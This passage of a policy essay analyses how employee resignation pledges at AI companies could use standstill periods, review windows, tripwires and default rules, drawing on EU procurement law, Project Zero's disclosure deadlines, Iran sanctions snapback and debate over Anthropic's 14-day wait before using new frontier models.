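European Union law on public contracts handles this problem well. In 1996 an Austrian ministry chose a supplier for a motorway data system and signed the contract the same day. The losing bidders found out from the press, too late to have the decision cancelled. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that bidders must be able to challenge such a decision before the contract is final.

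A 2007 directive wrote the ruling into law as a fixed standstill period. After telling bidders who has won, a public authority must usually wait at least 10 days before signing, or 15 if it does not send the notice electronically or by fax. The notice must give reasons for the decision and state how long the standstill lasts. If a losing bidder challenges the decision in time, the authority cannot sign until the reviewing body has at least decided whether to keep the contract on hold. An authority that signs too early may be fined, or have the contract cancelled or shortened.

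The notice is the most useful part to copy. It gives the other side a definite start date for the wait, so the authority gains nothing by keeping quiet. The wait also applies even when the authority is sure it chose correctly. An American railway, by contrast, can escape its duty to preserve the status quo by offering an arguable reading of its contract.

An AI company that accepted similar terms might sign a clause like this invented one:

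> The company will give the law firm 10 days' written notice before it publishes a model's weights, deploys a new frontier model internally or signs a contract covered by the red line. If the signatories send a demand within those 10 days, the company will not carry out the act until the panel rules or 14 days pass after the demand, whichever comes first. It may continue to prepare. If waiting would create an urgent security risk, the company may do what is necessary to remove that risk, and must explain its decision to the panel within one day.

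Allowing preparation during the delay makes the clause much less burdensome for the company, which can keep negotiating a contract or testing a model in isolation. But the company could also complete the disputed act in small steps, calling each one preparation, so the clause would need to state where preparation ends. For internal deployment, it might end when the company first uses the model on real research tasks.

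### What signatories can do without a standstill

Most companies would probably refuse such a clause, and no court will make them accept one. The signatories then have to rely on their own actions, starting with a fast track for acts that cannot be undone. Even the 48-hour ruling in the earlier example clause is too slow if the company has already begun uploading a model's weights. The fast track has to start when there is a sign that the act is coming, such as a launch date on an internal calendar. The pledge should also list the acts that qualify, because once a dispute begins, managers and signatories will disagree about which acts are reversible.

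Acting earlier means relying on weaker evidence, which produces more false alarms. The fast track should therefore lead to a short work stoppage instead of resignation. If 120 people stop work for two days over a false alarm, they lose 240 days of work and some goodwill, but most would probably keep their jobs. A stoppage also meets one of Schelling's conditions for compellence, that whoever applies the pressure can bear it until the other side gives way. Signatories should stop work only rarely, because American law gives little protection to repeated short strikes.

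In slides from 2018, the security research company NSI recommends countering faits accomplis through deterrence and reversal instead of defence. It warns that a clear public statement of policy does not always work, and suggests that a "tripwire" is often better. It cites the precedent of West Berlin, where the small Western garrison could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but an attack on it would probably have drawn the United States into a war.

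Signatories could create a mild tripwire by leaving signed stoppage notices with the law firm, which would send them as soon as the panel confirmed that the company had gone ahead. They would decide to stop work while they could still prevent all the harm, and would not have to decide again after the company had finished. But the notices would also go out if the panel was wrong. NSI adds that setting a tripwire can itself provoke the other side. A company that learned of the notices might hurry the act or start hiring replacements. A tripwire that depends on signatories who can withdraw at any time would also be less reliable than one that depends on soldiers in a surrounded city.

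Partial action during the window can slow the company only if the disputed act needs the signatories' work. A long training run needs engineers to fix failures, so refusals could delay it. But executives and lawyers can sign a contract without researchers' help, and one person with the right access can publish a model's weights. Partial action is therefore least effective against the fastest acts, where signatories need it most. However, if a company requires several people to approve each release, a signatory among them can refuse, although managers will know who is responsible.

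The best substitute is to treat completing the act during the window as a crossing in itself. Suppose the company gains 10 from finishing early and loses 20 if full action follows. If the panel has only a 45% chance of confirming the original allegation, the company's expected loss is 9, so it still gains by going ahead. It is much easier to prove that the company released a model before a certain date. If the panel has a 90% chance of confirming that, the expected loss rises to 18, more than the 10 it gains. These figures are invented and assume that the signatories keep their promise after the act is complete, which the stoppage notices would make more likely.

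This rule is fairest if the company has agreed to a standstill. Without that agreement, 12 signatories could halt a product launch for two weeks by sending a demand, and a company could reasonably object. The pledge could limit this power by allowing only one window for each disputed act and requiring the panel to find within two days that the allegation is plausible. If the company went ahead anyway, a stoppage would be a better response than resignation, because the signatories could end it in exchange for notice before the next release.

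### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In November 2026 Anthropic introduced its own delay as an experiment, one of the voluntary steps described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei also proposed principles for AI legislation, and suggested that a law might begin with a delay of 60 to 90 days and let a government agency extend it.

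The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if Anthropic were six model generations away from losing control, the waits would add only 84 days. He also objected that Amodei would not adopt the longer period without guarantees that competitors would do the same.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) was more positive, though he also wanted a longer wait. His group's model predicts that repeating the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Anthropic had also postponed its next pretraining run by six weeks while continuing other research, which the model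 predicts would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that signatories who can win only one standstill should ask for limits on how the company uses a new model rather than a pause in training.

The wait would be useful to a pledge because it comes before a specific act, one very similar to what the engineer in the example suspects. But it has some of the gaps of any voluntary promise. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, the restriction covers only capabilities research, and the experiment can end. Amodei reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. If they could confirm when training ended and check how staff used the model afterwards, signatories would not have to rely on Anthropic's word.

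The 14-day wait would also be slightly too short for the illustrative clause. Even if a second witness supported the engineer on the day training ended, the clause's three working days for a private warning and its 14-day window would together take 17 to 19 days. Signatories at Anthropic would have to skip the private warning, get a ruling early or persuade the company to extend the wait while a review was open.

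## How long the review window lasts and what happens when it ends

A longer review window lets signatories gather more evidence, but it also gives the company more time to win people over or finish the disputed act. The pledge has to set the length before anyone knows what the dispute will be about, and it has to state what happens if the window ends without a decision.

### Finding the best length

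The earlier comparison between acting at once and reviewing first treated the harm from delay as fixed. In that example, 20 of 100 suspicions were real, and a missed crossing did ten times as much harm as a false alarm. A full review prevented 64 false alarms but missed two real crossings, so its net value was 64 − 20 = 44, counting each false alarm as 1. Acting on the 18 crossings that reviewers confirmed was worth up to 180, if the action came in time. The best length for the review window depends on how quickly review produces the net benefit of 44 and how quickly delay reduces the 180.

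Reviewers tend to learn most at the start, when they read the obvious records. If they find 20% of what is left to find each day, the first day of review is worth 8.8, the second 7.0 and the fourteenth 0.5.

Suppose also that 5% of signatories withdraw each week, making full action proportionally less effective, and that the company has a 1% chance of finishing the act on any given day. Each day of waiting then removes about 1.7% of the value of full action, which is 3.1 on the first day and slightly less on each later day. Waiting a sixth day gains 2.9 and loses 2.8, but waiting a seventh gains only 2.3 and loses 2.8, so the window should close after six days.

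In general, let *G* be the net value of a full review and *a* the share of the remaining evidence that reviewers find each day. Let *V* be the value of timely full action and *k* the share of it that each day of waiting removes. Day *t* is worth adding if

*aG*(1 − *a*)^(*t* − 1) > *kV*(1 − *k*)^(*t* − 1).

When *a* is larger than *k*, the gains from waiting shrink faster than the losses, so if the first day fails this test, every later day fails too. In the example, the first day fails if waiting a day removes more than about 4.9% of the value of full action.

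The table shows the total harm for three kinds of act, with the other numbers unchanged. Ignoring all 100 suspicions would cause a total harm of 200.

| Chance each day that the company finishes the act | Act at once | 3-day window | 14-day window | 80-day window | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as with a release that is nearly ready | 80 | 148 | 211 | 216 | No window |
| 1%, as with a contract under negotiation | 80 | 68 | 77 | 171 | 6 days |
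| 0.1%, as with a long training run | 80 | 63 | 58 | 124 | 9 days |

Eighty days, the length of a Taft-Hartley injunction, is much too long in every row of the table. The table assumes that the remaining signatories act, however few they are. But the illustrative clause sets a floor of 80 people, and only 67 would be left after 80 days, so nobody would have to act and the harm would be 200 in each case. Fourteen days is reasonable for the slow act, but for the contract it is barely better than no review. For the nearly finished release, it is worse than ignoring every suspicion, so such acts need a fast track.

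Slow reviewers do not always justify a longer window. If they found only 10% of the remaining evidence each day in the contract case, the best length would fall from six days to four, because each extra day would reveal too little to justify the delay. If they found 40% a day, the best length would also be four days, because they would soon have most of what they needed. But the harm would be 77 with slow reviewers and 54 with fast ones. Organizers may therefore gain more by choosing a reviewer in advance and agreeing which records to open than by arguing over a few extra days.

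If the dispute is about when a model ran, access logs might settle it in an afternoon, but a dispute about what the model can do may require a new test. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that one such evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, so a three-day window is too short for that kind of question.

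If a test provided all 44 units of evidence on day 14, the group would lose 39 units by waiting for it in the contract case and 20 in the training case. Waiting would be worthwhile in both cases, though only just in the contract case. A 10-day window would be a bad compromise, because the group would lose about 30 units and still have no result.

More time cannot settle every question either. METR had unusual access to internal evidence when it reviewed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the evidence the company had redacted from publication had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about it. Once a panel reaches that point, extending the review by another week would lead to little except withdrawals.

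### What the company can do in the meantime

The pace of AI progress is another reason to keep the window short. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. The best public models had reached about 27 hours.

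| Length of window | Share of a doubling | Growth in the time horizon | A 27-hour horizon would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.03 | 2% | 27.5 hours |
| 14 days | 0.13 | 9% | 29.5 hours |
| 80 days | 0.73 | 66%, or about 1.7 times | 45 hours |

These figures describe the best available models over time, so they don't imply that the disputed model improves during its review. But a dispute about a model deployed in March might end in late May, after staff had moved on to its successor, and withdrawing the older model would then achieve little. A two-week review is much more likely to end before staff move on.

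The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although one possible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 3.6-month doubling time changed by 10% either way, the horizons would grow by a factor of between 1.6 and 1.8 over 80 days.

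A stronger objection is that test tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. If Naam is right, a company gains less from an 80-day delay than the table suggests, though the withdrawals would still make such a delay too long.

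A review window with a fixed number of days will also become outdated if progress speeds up. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, a seven-day window would allow the same 9% growth that a 14-day window allows now. Signatories could reconsider the length when they renew the pledge each year, so that nobody has to renegotiate it during a dispute.

### Project Zero's fixed deadline

Project Zero, a security research team at Google, has used fixed deadlines for more than a decade. When the team finds a flaw in a company's software, it reports the flaw privately and sets a date for publishing the details. Publication puts pressure on the company (the "vendor") because attackers can read the details too.

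Researchers had previously let vendors choose the timetable. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019), in a list of questions and answers that the team updated in July 2025. With a 90-day deadline, vendors fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time. The team introduced a 14-day grace period in February 2015, and the record since then was:

| Result, February 2015 to July 2025 | Flaws | Share |
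|---|---|---|
| Vendor fixed the flaw within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Vendor fixed it in the 14-day grace period | 238 | 12.4% |
| Project Zero published details with no fix available | 60 | 3.1% |

The team reported these figures itself, and nobody can know how quickly the same vendors would have worked without a deadline. But the change from the earlier practice is large, and one vendor's response time on the same product improved by 40% over seven years.

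The recent record is weaker. Project Zero's *reporting transparency 2025* and *reporting transparency*, which covers 2026, together list 84 flaws that were reported since June 2025, are at least 90 days old, and have either a recorded result or an expired deadline. Vendors fixed or otherwise resolved 73 of them (87%) within 104 days. Six flaws from 2026 were overdue in early November, and five of those were in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones. Project Zero's staff evidently give Google the same deadline as other vendors, but a deadline set by employees does not guarantee that their employer will meet it.

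On November 13, 2026, the team replaced this policy. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would publish details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The period will fall to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. AI has helped attackers find and exploit flaws faster, so a long private period protects users less than it used to. The team also reports far more flaws than before and could no longer negotiate with the vendor over each one.

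The gradual reduction came partly from vendors' objections. They warned that some companies might stop trying to meet an impossible deadline. Others might rush to fix the flaws that had deadlines and neglect worse ones. A pledge with a three-day window could have a similar effect. A company that needs a week to retrieve its records might conclude it will lose the staff anyway and spend the three days preparing for their departure.

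### Starting, pausing and extending the clock

The window should open when the company receives the written demand, as in the illustrative clause, and the law firm should record the time. If the window opened with the engineer's first private note, half of it could pass before the company knew there was a complaint.

Everyone affected also needs to know when the review window opens and closes. In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing each report within about a week, naming the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline but giving no technical details (Willis, 2025). Signatories who have promised to keep the dispute private could do something similar inside the company. The law firm could give every signatory and director the window's dates without describing the evidence, so that a manager could not claim a later date in a private conversation.

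Deadlines that fall on weekends or holidays can also cause disputes. Google (2015) moved any Project Zero deadline that fell on a weekend or American public holiday to the next working day. That is sensible for a deadline to reply, but a company could exploit it by acting over a long holiday. If a pledge moves its deadlines this way, any standstill should last until the new date.

Pauses are riskier because the company in a pledge dispute would benefit from one unless it had accepted a standstill. In merger reviews, the European Commission can stop the clock when companies fail to provide information it has requested. The pause hurts those companies because they usually cannot complete the merger until the review ends. The simplest rule for pledge disputes is never to pause the clock. A slightly more generous rule would let the panel pause it for a few days while an outside reviewer confirms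 that the disputed act has stopped.

Extensions need a limit for the same reason. Suppose there is an 80% chance that signatories grant each request for another seven days. With no limit on requests, a 14-day window would last 42 days on average. With a limit of one extension, it would last at most 21 days.

Under its old grace period, Project Zero gave a vendor 14 more days only if the vendor committed to delivering a fix within that time. The team granted longer extensions in 10 of 2,103 cases, including the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in computer processors, for which it allowed 216 days. A pledge could similarly allow an extension only if the company maintains a standstill and names the record or test result that will arrive in the extra week.

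Even a limited extension can become part of the normal timetable. Vendors fixed 95% of a set of 73 flaws within 90 days shortly before the grace period began, compared with 84.5% of flaws afterwards. The comparison exaggerates the drop, because the earlier set included only flaws that vendors had already fixed, which left out the slowest cases. The drop is still a reason to choose the shortest window that the group can accept with its extension included.

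### Why the answer may come on the last day

A company may also wait until the end of the window to respond, even without an extension. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker studied experiments in which pairs of people negotiated by computer over how to divide lottery tickets. If they didn't agree before time ran out, neither got any. Many pairs agreed only in the last seconds, and this clustering of agreements near the deadline changed much less with the details of the game than other results did.

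The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. In one sample of court cases published in 1983, 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of trial. American rail negotiators in 2022 also reached their agreement just before a strike could begin. Waiting can make sense for each side because a late offer leaves the other little time to ask for more.

A shorter deadline would bring the final moment closer, but it could also cause more negotiations to fail. In an experiment reported in *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, first proposals and concessions were very similar under different levels of time pressure, but people under more pressure failed to agree more often and were less likely to settle on an equal split. Time pressure increased failures more when first proposals were far apart.

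The main purpose of a review window is to establish what happened, and bargaining experiments leave that out. Two people can agree on a price in five seconds, but a reviewer needs longer to check a server log. The company's deadline for producing records therefore has to come well before the panel's deadline for ruling. The earlier 14-day timetable set the records deadline at day ten. In a seven-day window, the records would have to arrive by about day four.

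The experiments also had a definite end, after which the players could do nothing. A dispute over a pledge could continue after the window closes, because the company could still offer a repair while people are handing in their notice. If managers expect this, the last day of the window may have no special effect. The group could announce in advance that it will consider a late offer only after a work stoppage has begun, so that the company still faces a consequence for missing the deadline.

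### Three defaults at expiry

A default matters when the window closes without a decision, which may happen because the panel split, the company withheld the records, or a key witness withdrew. The pledge could adopt one of three simple rules: full action follows automatically, the signatories vote again, or the matter lapses.

Suppose 108 of the 120 signatories remain after two weeks. Of these, 45 want to resign, 30 do not, and 33 fail to vote. Any decision needs a majority of everyone remaining, which is 55 people.

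| Default | What happens with these votes | What a guilty company is likely to do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic full action unless a majority votes to stop it | The group resigns, because only 30 vote to stop | Repair the breach or produce evidence before the deadline | People resign over an allegation nobody has confirmed |
| Fresh vote, with a majority needed to act | Nobody has to resign, because only 45 vote for it | Persuade doubtful signatories or encourage them not to vote | People lose confidence in one another |
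| Lapse | Nobody has to resign | Say nothing until the window closes | The company learns that obstruction works |

The same people with the same opinions resign under one rule and stay under the other two. The default therefore affects how the company behaves long before the final day. Suppose a mass resignation would cost the company 20 and repairing the breach would cost 5. The company should repair the breach if the chance of a mass resignation is above 25%. If executives put that chance at 60% under automatic action and 20% under a fresh vote, they would repair the breach only under the automatic rule.

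A fresh vote can be strong. Workers never accepted the employer's final offer in the similar second votes held under Taft-Hartley. But after rejecting an offer, they could still choose whether to strike, and strikers expected to return to their jobs afterwards. A vote to resign is much harder to win, particularly when each person is unsure how many others will follow. A secret ballot run by the law firm would protect voters from the company, but they would still have to make the promise a second time.

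### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

The United Nations used an automatic default in the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries. The deal lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, a participating state could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the old sanctions returned, a process known as snapback.

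France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the 30 days on August 28, 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran restored access for inspectors, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They later concluded that Iran had not met these conditions. On September 19, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four of the Council's 15 votes, with nine against. A week later, a proposal from Russia and China for a six-month delay also won four votes. The sanctions returned on September 27.

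The sanctions returned because that was the default unless the Council voted to stop them. The deal's designers had chosen this rule because they anticipated that Russia or China could veto a new resolution to restore the sanctions.

An earlier stage of the same deal worked much less well. In January 2020, the three European governments began its formal dispute process. Several steps had 15-day limits, which the participants extended by agreement. The dispute was still unresolved when the Europeans triggered snapback more than five years later. The 30-day snapback stage ended on time because extending it required a vote that opponents of an extension could block.

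Snapback also shows why a pledge must state who can open a review window. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to trigger snapback in August 2020. Most Council members replied that it had no right to do so because it was no longer a participant. The United States declared the sanctions restored a month later, but most other countries ignored it. If any former employee or outside campaigner could claim to open a review window, a company would have an equally good reason to ignore the demand.

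The threat of automatically restored sanctions did not persuade Iran to meet the Europeans' conditions in time, and Russia and China refused to recognize the sanctions once they were restored. A rule can change the legal position without a vote, but people still have to carry it out. This is a larger problem for a pledge, because a mass resignation requires dozens of people to each decide to leave.

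### Choosing between credibility and judgement

Automatic action is credible at Project Zero largely because one employee can publish a report without anyone on the team losing income. The team also believes that publishing a few unfixed flaws does little to help attackers in the short term, so it can tolerate a harsh result in one case. It has now made the rule even simpler by no longer deciding whether a vendor has fixed the flaw before it publishes. A resignation pledge could not sensibly copy that change, because people would have to leave even after the company had repaired the breach.

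The signatories also have good reason to want to look at the facts again. Earlier figures suggested that a group should be at least 75% sure before resigning together. If the panel has not ruled by the deadline, it has probably not reached that level. Automatic resignation would then commit people to act on evidence they had agreed was too weak. The earlier example clause has this fault, since its signatories must resign after the extension unless a majority votes against resigning.

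A temporary work stoppage is a better automatic step because it requires less certainty. If a mistaken stoppage would do as much harm as a justified one would do good, the group needs to be more than 50% sure. The earlier estimate of 60% for a company that refuses a confidential reviewer would be enough. The stoppage also keeps pressure on the company while the group seeks the missing evidence.

The cause of the delay should matter too. If the company cooperated fully and the panel still cannot decide, an automatic stoppage would punish it for an uncertainty it did not create. A fresh vote is fairer in that case. If the company withheld records, a vote or a lapse would reward it. A revised ending to the illustrative clause might read:

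The review window lasts seven days, or 14 if the panel finds on the first day that it needs a new technical test. The window does not pause, but the panel may extend it once, by up to seven days, if the company maintains a standstill and names the evidence that will arrive. If the window ends without a ruling and the panel finds that the company withheld evidence, every signatory stops work on the next working day until the reviewer has access. If the panel instead finds that the company cooperated, the signatories hold a secret ballot within two days and resign only if a majority of those remaining vote to. If the panel makes neither finding, the same stoppage begins.

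The last sentence is needed because a panel that cannot decide whether a crossing took place may also be unable to decide whether the company cooperated. Without it, the clause would have a second deadline with no default outcome. The stoppage still carries the legal risks described earlier, so the organizers would need legal advice on a walkout over their particular red line.
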